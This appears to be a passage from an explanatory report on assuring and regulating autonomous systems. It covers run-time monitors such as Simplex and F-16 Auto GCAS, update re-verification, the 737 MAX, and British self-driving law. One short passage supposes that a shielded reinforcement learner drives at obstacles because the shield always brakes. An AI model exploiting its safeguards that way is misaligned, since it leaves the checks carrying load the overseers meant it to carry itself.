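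*We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, cites the sociologist Brian Wynne's 1988 description of technology as a large experiment carried out in real time, whose implications nobody could fully understand beforehand. On that view, driverless cars are unusual mainly because the regulations acknowledge that their use is an experiment.

Regulators can reply that no amount of testing before approval would remove the uncertainty. The 2022 regulation gives an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. By the 3/T rule, supporting that figure would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles, each running for 3,000 hours a year, would need nearly seven years to accumulate those hours. An authority that insisted on this evidence first could never approve anything, and if the vehicles are safer than human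 drivers, people would suffer avoidable injuries in the meantime. Monitoring after approval also reveals situations that nobody thought to test, and lets the authority withdraw a vehicle that performs badly.

By the same numbers, if the vehicles were ten times as dangerous as the target, the fleet would cause about four or five deaths in its first year. The authority would soon know something was wrong, but only because people had died. Reports of near misses and minor collisions could give an earlier warning, and a smaller first fleet would put fewer people at risk. Eriksson is right that approval leaves the question open, but that seems acceptable if the safety case gives good reasons to expect a low rate of harm and the authority can detect a mistake and act on it quickly.

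Europe may not yet be well equipped for that. *Europe is driving blind into the era of assisted driving*, an opinion piece from the European Transport Safety Council, complains that national oversight is fragmented and little data is shared. It proposes an EU agency that would collect data on automated and assisted driving, investigate serious collisions independently and publish its findings. Investigators also need to be able to explain their findings. After the 2016 crash between a Tesla on Autopilot and a white truck, American investigators could establish that the system had not detected the truck, but not why it had failed to do so.

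### Self-certification in the United States

As of October 2026, American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a vehicle before it goes on sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects afterwards and order a recall. Its standards mostly concern equipment such as brakes and airbags, and none specifies how well an automated system must drive. A company can therefore sell a driverless car without showing any federal official a safety case. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft global rules and on how they might relate to future American measures, but has not adopted them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agency began updating its voluntary guidance in July, may include a chapter on safety cases, and will take comments until July 2027. Covington's *Federal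 Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that NHTSA spent the first half of the year seeking to relax rules for manufacturers. The agency also wants to keep requiring companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving for another three years, using revised reports that it describes as less burdensome and more focused on safety.

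## Checks during operation and after updates

The evidence builders gather before a system is used supports predictions about its behaviour only while the system and its surroundings stay close to what the builders assumed. But brakes wear, updates change the software, and in summer leaves can hide road signs that were visible in winter. Builders can have the system check itself while it runs, and they can work out which evidence to renew after a change.

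### Switching to a controller that engineers can trust

Run-time assurance means checking a system while it operates and switching to a simpler, trusted behaviour when it is about to cross a limit. The best-known design for this is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. It has three parts:

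- An advanced controller runs the system most of the time. It may be a neural network, and nobody has to verify it.
- A fallback controller does something simple that engineers can verify, such as braking until the car stops.
- A monitor, which engineers also verify, predicts the next state. If the fallback would then be too late, the monitor switches to it now.

Take the car from the stopping-distance proof, which travels at a steady 10 m/s and needs 15 metres to stop. Its monitor decides every 0.2 seconds, and the car covers two metres in that time:

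| Free road now | Free road at the next decision | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 18 m | Leaves the advanced controller in charge |
| 18 m | 16 m | Leaves the advanced controller in charge |
| 16 m | 14 m | Switches to the fallback, which brakes |

The car has 16 metres free and needs 15 to stop, so if it brakes now, it stops one metre before the obstacle. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but if the monitor waited one more period, the car would have only 14 metres left and would hit the obstacle at about 11 km/h.

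A monitor has to act well before the system it watches breaks any rule. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

Engineers need to prove two claims before the car goes into use:

1. From 10 m/s, the fallback always stops the car within 15 metres.
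2. The monitor lets the advanced controller continue only if at least 15 metres will be free at the next decision.

If the car starts with at least 15 metres free, it still has at least that much at every later decision until the fallback takes over, so it never reaches the obstacle. Both claims hold regardless of how the advanced controller makes its choices.

The proof needs a limit on what any controller could do in 0.2 seconds. If the motor can accelerate the car at 2 m/s², a bad command could bring it to 10.4 m/s by the next decision. The monitor would then have to require 18.1 metres of free road now, instead of 17. Engineers can measure a motor's maximum acceleration, which is much easier than predicting a neural network's commands.

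Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to repeat this proof when they change the advanced controller. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) recommends the design for learned components because nobody can trace their code to requirements. The component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture is meant to keep that behaviour from affecting safety.

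That is true only of the dangers the monitor checks for. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the advanced controller. If the controller kept driving at obstacles, run-time assurance would prevent collisions, but the car would brake constantly and might never reach its destination.

Some fallbacks are too complicated to prove safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replace the proof of the fallback with checks made while the system runs. They prove that the architecture is safe, and in one case study groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided colliding even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The checks still need a reliable model of how the aircraft move.

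### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on F-16 fighters since late 2014, with a human pilot in the role of the unverified controller. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover immediately, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path is about to enter a safety buffer above the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

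Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted at him over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS took over and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. The laboratory also says that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 deaths, and that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. These figures come from organisations that developed the system, and counting saves does not show how often it failed or acted unnecessarily. Still, an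 unconscious pilot in a steep dive would very probably have died without it. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the service was still expanding and upgrading the system.

Auto GCAS shows that a monitor and a simple fallback can work in service, but its task is easier than a driverless car's because the ground does not move and the aircraft carries a map of it. Engineers have begun to apply the same design to autopilots. Ancel (2024) describes a flight-test system for urban drones in which the safety functions run independently of an unassured autopilot.

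### Shielding a system while it learns

Reinforcement learning relies on trial and error, but a car cannot learn about collisions that way on a real street. One remedy is a shield, which is run-time assurance applied during training.

At each step, the shield allows only actions that would leave the system able to stay safe. The car in the example could only brake when it had 16 metres of free road, but with 30 metres it could try anything the motor allows and learn which choice gives the smoothest ride. The rule that restricted the Road Runner program's moves in the Atari experiment served the same purpose.

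A learner that has always had a shield may never learn to avoid danger by itself. If it earns no penalty when the shield intervenes, it may drive straight at obstacles because the shield always brakes. Builders should therefore keep the shield after training and treat frequent interventions as a fault to correct.

Dunlap, Rowanhill and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, study an autopilot that uses reinforcement learning to fly in formation. A separate run-time system prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside a permitted area. The researchers begin with a method of accident analysis to decide what that system must prevent. This step matters because such a system blocks only actions that somebody has defined as unsafe.

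### What a monitor cannot fix

The monitor in the switching example has to detect whether 16 metres of road are free. If it relies on the camera network and the network misses a pedestrian, the monitor treats the road as clear and leaves the advanced controller in charge. A separate sensor, such as a laser scanner, makes it less likely that the monitor and the controller will make the same mistake, though fog may affect both the camera and the scanner.

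Faulty data can also make a fallback dangerous. Hobbs and colleagues note that if an F-16's navigation unit failed, Auto GCAS could in principle roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore tests its own data, and its requirements forbid an automatic recovery when a supporting part has failed. This keeps the system from causing a crash, but it also leaves the pilot without automatic protection against flying into the ground.

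A check can go wrong even when it catches what it was designed to catch. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) describes a bug in the Boeing 787's position-reporting equipment. Developers gave the software a check for misaligned data packets and a routine to recover from them. But they set no standard for the recovery routine and did not monitor it in testing, so they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long recovery took.

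Some systems have no simple safe state to return to. A car can usually stop, although stopping in a motorway lane creates a new danger. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that an aeroplane could fly in a circle known to be clear and that a spacecraft could move to a safe orbit. A lander that is low on fuel and close to the Moon's surface can do neither. Even for a car, no fallback helps if somebody steps out eight metres ahead and the car needs 15 metres to stop.

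False alarms are also a problem. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch Auto GCAS off. Its designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study, pilots dived at the ground from various angles and started to recover when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The designers concluded that the system should act only in the last 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to recover.

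That margin suits a fighter pilot who has to fly low. A hospital shuttle can brake earlier, because an unnecessary stop delays its passengers by only a few seconds. But a monitor that keeps switching the fallback on and off near the limit will wear out the brakes and make people sick. To prevent this, engineers can keep the fallback in control until the danger has clearly passed, or use a filter that changes each command only as much as safety requires. The filter gives a smoother ride but needs more computation.

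A monitor can also detect a problem without being able to determine the right response. Leahy and colleagues imagine one that detects that a car's brakes have weakened. The car could brake earlier, drive only in less hazardous conditions, or stop altogether. If the brakes in the switching example slow the car by only 4 m/s² instead of 5, it needs 17.5 metres to stop, and the fallback that engineers proved safe is no longer safe. Slowing to 9 m/s would bring the stopping distance back below 15 metres, but the car can rely on that response only if somebody worked it out and verified it in advance.

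The ispace lander's software had the same problem when it detected a conflict between two altitudes and trusted the wrong one.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can add an out-of-distribution detector to check whether a camera image resembles the network's training data, which a distance monitor does not do. The detector scores how unusual each input is, for example by comparing the network's internal response with its responses to training images, and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that a perception component be able to answer "unknown", so that the rest of the system does not treat a guess as a fact.

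Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar images but also produces more false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 1% of familiar ones, and one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar. At ten images a second, it would raise roughly one correct alarm and 100 false ones every 17 minutes. The car could wait for ten alarms in a row before responding, which would remove the brief false alarms, but at 10 m/s it would travel about ten metres further in that time.

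Those percentages are invented, and measured ones need careful reading because testers can measure a detector only on unfamiliar images they have thought to collect. A detector trained on dry roads may recognise 95% of snow scenes as unusual but far fewer images of white trucks against a bright sky. The measured rate is therefore least informative about conditions nobody listed, which is where the detector is needed most.

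An unfamiliar image also doesn't always lead to a mistake, since the network may classify a strange scene correctly and get an ordinary one wrong. Leahy and colleagues add that these detectors are not designed to show when a system's model of itself or its surroundings has become inaccurate. They want methods that can distinguish a car outside its intended conditions from a car whose description of those conditions is wrong. In the first case the car should leave those conditions or stop, but in the second its builders have to correct the description, because other cars will have the same problem.

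A detector of this kind is useful for adding caution, such as by giving the car a reason to slow down, but it is a weak basis for claiming in advance that the car will notice every situation it cannot handle.

### What an update voids

An update voids the evidence that depended on whatever changed. For the car in the switching example, some typical changes would have these effects:

| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that still applies |
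|---|---|---|
| Retrained advanced controller | Tests of how well the car drives | Proof about the monitor and fallback |
| Retrained camera network that also supplies the monitor | Sensing tests and any proofs about the network | Stopping theorem and brake tests |
| Different brakes | Brake tests and the 15-metre figure | Stopping theorem, with a new braking figure |
| Service in another town | The argument that test conditions match use | Stopping theorem, and brake tests if the roads are similar |

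In incremental re-verification, engineers follow the recorded links from the changed part to every claim that relies on it, and verify only those claims again. This can save a great deal of effort, but only if the records include every dependency between parts. Engineers also run regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that the update has not broken anything.

Suppose an update installs a larger advanced controller that shares a computer with the monitor and slows it down, so that the monitor decides every 0.4 seconds instead of every 0.2. With 18 metres free, the monitor still assumes a 0.2-second interval, calculates that 16 metres will be left at its next decision, and lets the controller continue, but only 14 metres are left by then. The proof about the monitor and the fallback no longer holds, even though their code hasn't changed. Engineers have to show that the monitor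 keeps its own share of computing time, or give it a separate computer.

Tate and colleagues warn that a change in requirements during development can have the same effect on earlier approvals. The team then has to make the change and also renew the argument for using the system.

A system that keeps learning in use is in effect constantly updating itself. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, say that complexity and possible continued learning make neural controllers difficult or impossible to certify under American military airworthiness criteria. They apply assurance arguments to a neural controller with run-time assurance around it. If only the advanced controller learns, the proof about the monitor can remain valid. But tests of how comfortably or efficiently the vehicle drives go out of date, and the fallback may have to intervene more often.

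The safety argument can also change during use. Leahy and colleagues discuss "dynamic assurance cases", which link a system's requirements to information that may change after deployment. Suppose the car's safety argument depends on braking of at least 5 m/s² and the car measures 4. The car could mark the stopping claim as unsupported, alert its operator and adopt the lower speed that engineers verified for weaker brakes. This is easy for a number the car can measure, but much harder for an assumption such as "pedestrians here behave like those in the test town".

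Leahy and colleagues would ultimately like a system to renew its own verification, for instance by running new simulations. They concede that someone would then have to verify the component that does this. *Assured Autonomy* calls for any such changes to the argument for the system's safety to be transparent to everyone with a stake in the system. This seems essential, because people would have little reason to trust a safety argument that the system could change without their knowledge.

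### Licences that widen with experience

Tate and colleagues, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, propose "evidence-based licensure", which treats approval more like a driving licence. An authority would permit a system to carry out certain missions in certain conditions, and extend the permission as evidence accumulated.

They give the example of a reconnaissance drone that plans its own route. Strong wind pushes it off course and makes it misjudge its speed, which is most dangerous near trees and buildings. Its licences might come in this order:

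1. light winds over flat ground;
2. either stronger winds or ground with obstacles, but not both;
3. general use.

The middle step matters because a drone that is safe in each condition separately may not be safe in both together. If the drone completed 3,000 flights in light winds without a collision, the 3/T rule would give 95% confidence that its collision rate is at most one in 1,000 such flights. Those flights would not directly test a gust beside a building, so the last licence needs its own evidence.

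Data from the field can support the next licence or lead the authority to narrow an existing one. A learning system would be retested periodically, or after a monitor found that its decisions had drifted from the intended behaviour. If it did worse than before, its operators might be able to reset it to its original state.

Licensing in steps fits the gradual deployment of driverless cars and manufacturers' duty under current vehicle rules to monitor cars after sale. Like the staged supervision that Porter and colleagues proposed, it still needs other evidence to justify the first step. Tate and colleagues judged in 2016 that existing methods were not sufficient to support fielding autonomous systems that learn. In their companion volume, they add that run-time checks also need verification.

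### The case for relying on run-time assurance

Sifakis and Harel (2022) make the fullest argument for this shift in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*. Safety engineers traditionally list the hazards a system might face and design a way to detect, contain and recover from each. Sifakis and Harel cite an analysis of autonomous vehicles that found 176 types of hazard, which make 15,400 possible pairs, not counting hazards missing from the list.

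Sifakis and Harel also argue that checking each vehicle separately is not enough. Four cars can arrive at a four-way stop together, all obey the right-of-way rule, and wait for each other forever. They conclude that formally verifying an autonomous system's overall behaviour is not feasible. For hazards that are hard to predict, they favour a trusted monitor that checks a few essential properties and hands over to a trusted system when any of those properties is at risk.

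The main advantage of a monitor is that it can respond to a danger whose cause nobody has identified. The car in the switching example brakes at 16 metres whether its controller has a programming mistake, has misread a sign or is under attack by a hacker. However, designers still have to choose what to monitor, and a car that monitors only its distance to obstacles will not detect smoke from its battery.

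In Sifakis and Harel's approach, engineers who use run-time checks must still build the trusted parts from explicit models and validate them in advance. They must also understand the vehicle's motion well enough to detect a violation while there is time to prevent harm. For the system as a whole, Sifakis and Harel consider simulation and testing the only realistic method of validation, and they call for better ways to relate simulated miles to real ones.

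With their approach, a builder has to predict much less about the learned controller, but still has to predict what the sensors will detect, how quickly a danger can develop and whether the fallback will work in that situation. For a slow shuttle with a separate scanner and good brakes, those predictions are much easier to support with evidence. The approach helps far less with a lander in its final descent, because the builder still has to show that the main controller will land it.

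## Who answers for a verification claim

Every verification method depends on human judgements, for example that the tests resemble actual use or that a fallback will work in time. If a judgement is wrong and someone gets hurt, others will ask who made it and why, who could have stopped the release, and who will pay compensation.

### Four kinds of accountability

Suppose the hospital shuttle has been running for six months. It used to stop for drizzle, so the company set its laser scanner to ignore faint echoes. One frosty morning, the laundry's vent blows steam across the route while a patient is crossing. The steam hides her from the camera and weakens the scanner's echo so much that the shuttle detects her only four metres ahead. It needs 7.5 metres to stop, so it hits her at about 15 km/h and seriously injures her. The shuttle was within its specified operating conditions, which covered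 the route, daylight and a top speed but did not mention steam.

| Accountability | What it requires | What people need to find after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Records that let others reconstruct why the company made its claim | The scanner data, the software version and the reasons for ignoring faint echoes |
| Professional | Named, competent people who sign the claim and are free to refuse | The engineer who approved the change to the scanner |
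| Organisational | Reviewers who are independent of the schedule, and someone with the power to stop a release | Any earlier warning about the laundry, and the person who could have suspended the service |
| Legal | Someone who owes the injured person a remedy | A company or insurer that pays the patient |

The records should show whether the engineers considered steam and dismissed it or never thought of it. If they dismissed it, someone has to defend that judgement. If they never thought of it, investigators should ask how they searched for hazards. Walking the route in January would probably have revealed the vent. Engineers cannot honestly sign a statement that they have listed every condition, but they can sign one that someone walked the route in each season.

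Suppose a technician had reported in November that the shuttle failed to slow for a trolley in the steam. The report would have helped only if it reached someone who could stop the service and had no reason to ignore it. DO-178C requires someone other than the developer to make some checks, but that person may have the same employer and deadline.

A company can do well on one kind of accountability and badly on the others. An insurer might pay the patient promptly while the shuttles keep running past the vent. Fear of lawsuits can make the records worse if lawyers advise engineers to write down fewer of their doubts.

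Responsibility can also be split between companies. Mondaq's *How Will The Transport Manager's Role Change When Fleets Become Automated?* describes a hypothetical self-driving lorry that leaves its depot with mud on a sensor and fails to detect another vehicle. Investigators would examine the driving system and ask why anyone let it leave in that state. The lorry's builder and the fleet's owner need to agree beforehand who checks the sensor and who can keep the lorry in the depot.

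### Judging people in place of machines

American aviation relies heavily on engineers who check their own employer's work. Downer argues that the FAA has little choice. An aircraft could pass every test and still be unsafe, so someone has to make judgements that no rulebook settles. The people who work on the aircraft every day are best able to make those judgements, and the FAA's staff would lack their close knowledge even with unlimited money.

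The FAA appoints some of the manufacturer's engineers as "designees", who oversee tests and calculations on its behalf. They usually have 15 to 20 years' experience, and the manufacturer pays them. In March 1980 there were about three designees for each member of the FAA's certification staff. By 1992 there were 11, and more than 30 in some sections dealing with the most complex systems. Congress's auditors concluded in 1993 that designees were doing 90 to 95% of all regulatory activities.

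Downer reports that the FAA delegated almost all the certification work on the Boeing 747-400's flight management system. An internal review found that FAA staff did not know the system well enough to contribute usefully to the test requirements.

In Downer's account, the FAA mainly judges whether the engineers are competent and honest, and relies on their judgement of the aircraft. It talks to them constantly and learns who has a good reputation. He thinks that if people who matter had serious doubts about a design, the FAA would probably hear about it.

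Defenders of the arrangement argue that manufacturers want safe aircraft because crashes reduce their sales. Accidents to the DC-10 in the 1970s and 1980s did lasting damage to its manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, which eventually merged with Boeing. Downer finds this argument credible but incomplete. Manufacturers often risk the whole company on a new model, and engineers who helped build a system are unlikely to be its most impartial judges.

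Downer makes a good case for delegating detailed checks, but a much weaker one for delegating the assumptions behind them. An outsider can ask what happens if a particular sensor fails without having worked at Boeing for 20 years.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a sensor gave a false reading of the angle at which the wing met the air. In response, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS so that the new model would handle like earlier 737s.

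Official investigations identified several assumptions that nobody had challenged effectively:

- **One sensor was enough.** An early version of MCAS also needed a second signal, from high g-forces, before it acted. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and dropped that condition. It also raised the furthest MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.
- **Pilots would react quickly.** Boeing assumed that they would recognise the problem and begin to correct it within about four seconds.
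- **The failure would not be catastrophic.** Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the false sensor reading, which set off several other alarms on the real flights.
- **Pilots did not need to know about MCAS.** Boeing left it out of the flight manual.

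Some people at Boeing had reasons to doubt these assumptions. According to the House Transportation Committee's final report (2020), a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator session took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing had not shared this result with the FAA. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

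The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew Boeing had made MCAS more powerful, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

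This is strong evidence against Downer's expectation that serious doubts would reach the regulator. However, the arrangement had changed since the period he described. From 2009 Boeing ran its own certification unit and chose and managed the people in it. About 45 FAA staff oversaw some 1,500 of them, so the agency could hardly know them personally. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

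In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to aircraft manufacturers but changed the terms. The FAA must approve new members of the manufacturers' units that do this work. It must also review assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates the approval of critical design features. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The law also prohibits managers from interfering with the units' work.

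These changes address what went wrong with MCAS, but they do not make the designees independent of their employer. In February 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the order in which they furlough staff.

Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay more than $2.5 billion, including $500 million for the victims' families, to resolve a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Prosecutors charged only one individual, a former chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

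### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

Boeing's engineers could have predicted how MCAS would respond to a false reading, because people had written its rules. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that this isn't true of machines that learn:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough to predict its behaviour and can control it.
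2. A machine that learns in use changes the rules it follows, so its maker and its operator can no longer fully predict or control it.
3. They are therefore not responsible for what it does as a result. The machine cannot be responsible either, so nobody is.

Madeleine Clare Elish describes a different danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). When an automated system fails, the nearest person may be blamed even if they had little control over what happened, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside.

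The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe shows how this can happen. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the immediate cause was the test driver's failure to watch the road while she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and doing too little about the inattention that automation encourages. Prosecutors did not charge the company, but they charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had a duty to watch the road, but Uber had given one person a task that people do badly, which is watching a machine that rarely needs help.

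The best reply to Matthias is that people can assign duties before anything goes wrong. A company may be unable to predict what its network will do, but it knows this before releasing the network and controls whether to release it. The law already holds people liable for things they cannot fully control. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay for the harm it does, even if nobody could have predicted the day it escaped. Deborah Johnson similarly argues in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on how people choose to assign responsibility.

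Matthias's argument is also weaker for a frozen network, because the network's rules no longer change after testing. He may still be right that nobody deserves moral blame for some accidents. If the engineers searched carefully and the steam came from a vent that the hospital had installed the night before, it would be hard to call them negligent. Even then, the patient can receive compensation and the company can have a duty to investigate.

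Giving someone a duty without real power can itself create a crumple zone. An engineer should accept such a role only if they will be able to see the evidence and stop the release.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has written many of these duties into law before self-driving cars are in wide use. The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle if it can drive itself safely and legally in particular locations and circumstances. The authorisation must specify those locations and circumstances, so the legal approval includes something close to the operational design domain.

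The Act and its regulations divide the duties among several parties:

- An "authorised self-driving entity", typically the vehicle's manufacturer or the software's developer, must ensure that the vehicle continues to meet the test.
- A licensed operator must detect and respond to problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle is in charge.
- Either company may have to nominate an individual who answers for the safety information it gives the government.

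The insurer pays the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault, according to an overview on Mondaq. That rule comes from a separate 2018 Act and has applied since 2021 to vehicles the government has listed as self-driving.

Suppose the whole Act had been in force when the shuttle crashed. If nobody had noticed the steam, the insurer would pay the patient. The transport secretary could suspend the authorisation on mere suspicion that the shuttle was no longer safe in all the authorised circumstances. If the technician had reported the trolley in November and the company had left this out of safety information it was required to provide, the omission would be an offence punishable by up to five years in prison. The maximum would rise to 14 years because the missing information would have revealed a higher risk of such a crash and someone was seriously injured.

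If the company gives false safety information or withholds safety information, the nominated individual also commits the offence, unless they can prove that they took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers are liable if they consented to or connived in the offence. These rules should discourage companies from hiding what they know. However, the Act requires only that the nominated individual agree to the role. It does not guarantee them the power to stop a release, so the detailed regulations or the company will have to provide it.

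If a car sometimes needs a person to take over, the Act gives that person some protection against becoming a crumple zone. They are generally not responsible for how the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. When the car signals them to take over, it must allow enough time, keep driving safely in the meantime and cope if they do not respond. The protection ends when that time runs out, so its value depends heavily on how long the person is given. A few seconds might be enough for someone watching the road but not for someone who is asleep.

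Legal responsibility also depends on technical records. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that insurers will need the vehicle's data to establish whether a person or the software was in control. But Clinch and Chamberlayne point out that the draft Statement of Safety Principles does not expressly cover data collection, so other rules will have to cover it.

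Most of these duties do not apply yet. The official text of the Act, updated to 11 June 2026, shows all of Part 1 as not in force. Digital Policy Alert gives the dates of provisions that have taken effect in *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* and in its notice on sections 55 and 56. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* gives the date for the marketing rules.

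| Provision | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Part 1 | Authorisation, the responsible companies and offences about safety information | Not in force as of June 2026 |
| Protection for the person in charge | Responsibility while the car drives itself | Not in force as of January 2026 |
| Sections 55 and 56 | Treating software as part of the vehicle, including in the law on tampering | In force since 1 January 2026 |
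| Part 5 | Permits for automated passenger services | Mostly in force since 15 May 2026, but without its civil sanctions |
| Marketing rules | Restrictions on describing unauthorised vehicles as self-driving | In force from 7 January 2027 |

The transport secretary cannot authorise any vehicle under Part 1 until Parliament has approved the safety principles. techUK expects another consultation on the wider rules around the turn of the year. But companies can already seek permits for passenger services, and some hope to start in London in 2026. Passengers might therefore ride in driverless taxis before the Act's main duties and penalties apply.

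The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) explains that the government grants these permits but needs the consent of Transport for London, the city's transport authority. This gives a public body outside the industry the power to stop a service. The authority had not yet published the guidance it will use to decide whether to consent, and it has no say over trials. The committee wants Transport for London to take over licensing altogether.

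### Weapons that need review before use

A remedy after a weapon has been used is often worthless, since the victims may be dead and a court may never hear the case. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions therefore requires a review before use. A state that is studying, developing or acquiring a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

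An advance review is also necessary because commanders have legal duties during an attack. They must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and they can do neither without a reasonably good prediction of what the weapon will strike. The law also prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target. To review a weapon that selects its own targets, lawyers need evidence of how often it misidentifies people and in which conditions.

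The review covers the weapon's expected use, so it depends on a description of operating conditions, as a car's approval does. If a state reviews a weapon for use against ships at sea and then deploys it near a fishing port, the review's conclusion may no longer apply.

The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own military rules. In 2023 the Pentagon also required senior officials to approve many kinds of autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. These duties put named people on record before anyone is at risk. But each state reviews its own weapons, and Article 36 does not require it to publish the result, so outsiders usually cannot check the reasoning.

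### What the public asks

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers interviewed 50 people working on self-driving cars in Britain, the United States and Europe, and heard two kinds of argument that the cars are safe. Some developers relied on numbers, such as millions of miles without a serious crash. Others wanted safety built into the design, and asked how a system reaches its decisions, what happens when a part fails and who will sign off on it.

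Developers who rely on numbers judge the car by its results. One AI specialist compared neural networks to vaccines, which people accept on statistical evidence without knowing exactly how they work. But vaccines reach the public only after staged trials and approval by an authority that can refuse them, so the comparison supports strong institutions as much as statistics. Several interviewees also pointed out that some miles are much easier to drive than others. The London Assembly Transport Committee similarly doubted safety claims based on studies in American cities, and San Francisco's former transport director questioned them in his evidence.

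Engineers who favoured safety by design were more likely to have worked on other safety-critical systems. One insisted that someone inside the company must be personally responsible for approving a system, and believed that nobody could take that responsibility for a deep neural network whose decisions they could not explain. This is a serious objection to signing for the network's behaviour as a whole, but it goes too far if the engineer signs only a limited claim, such as that the brakes will work whatever the network does.

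Members of the public had broader concerns than either group of engineers addressed. In 2018 and 2019, Britain's Department for Transport commissioned workshops with 150 people in five places. Participants wanted proof of safety, but they also asked who would benefit, whether jobs would disappear and who would be accountable. One woman wondered how she could be sure of her safety in a shared driverless car late at night. The danger there comes from another passenger, which collision statistics don't measure.

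These questions affect which requirements a builder should verify. The London committee reports that the vehicles on trial are not wheelchair accessible, and that it heard no convincing plans for passengers who suffer an assault or a medical emergency. A company could show that its cars rarely crash and still leave these people without a safe service.

### Independent assessors: access, competence and pay

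An outside assessor can challenge a builder's claim without being under the builder's deadline, but needs access to the evidence. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), British assessors of AI systems say that a lack of information hinders their work. The companies they examine may not share it because they worry about trade secrets or security, or because they don't realise how risky their systems are.

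An assessor who sees only the shuttle company's summary would learn that the sensors missed nobody in 30,000 encounters. To find the problem with steam, the assessor would need the record of the change to the scanner and permission to test the shuttle on its actual route. A hospital could require both in the purchase contract, while it can still refuse to buy. Outside evaluators at AI laboratories depend on similar permission.

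Assessors also need to be competent, and buyers have little way to tell whether they are. Britain had more than 524 companies in the AI assurance market in 2024, and the sector employs an estimated 12,500 people. The department says the quality of these companies' services is unclear. Some organisations issue certificates of competence, but the national accreditation service has accredited none of them. The department also cites a World Privacy Forum finding that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

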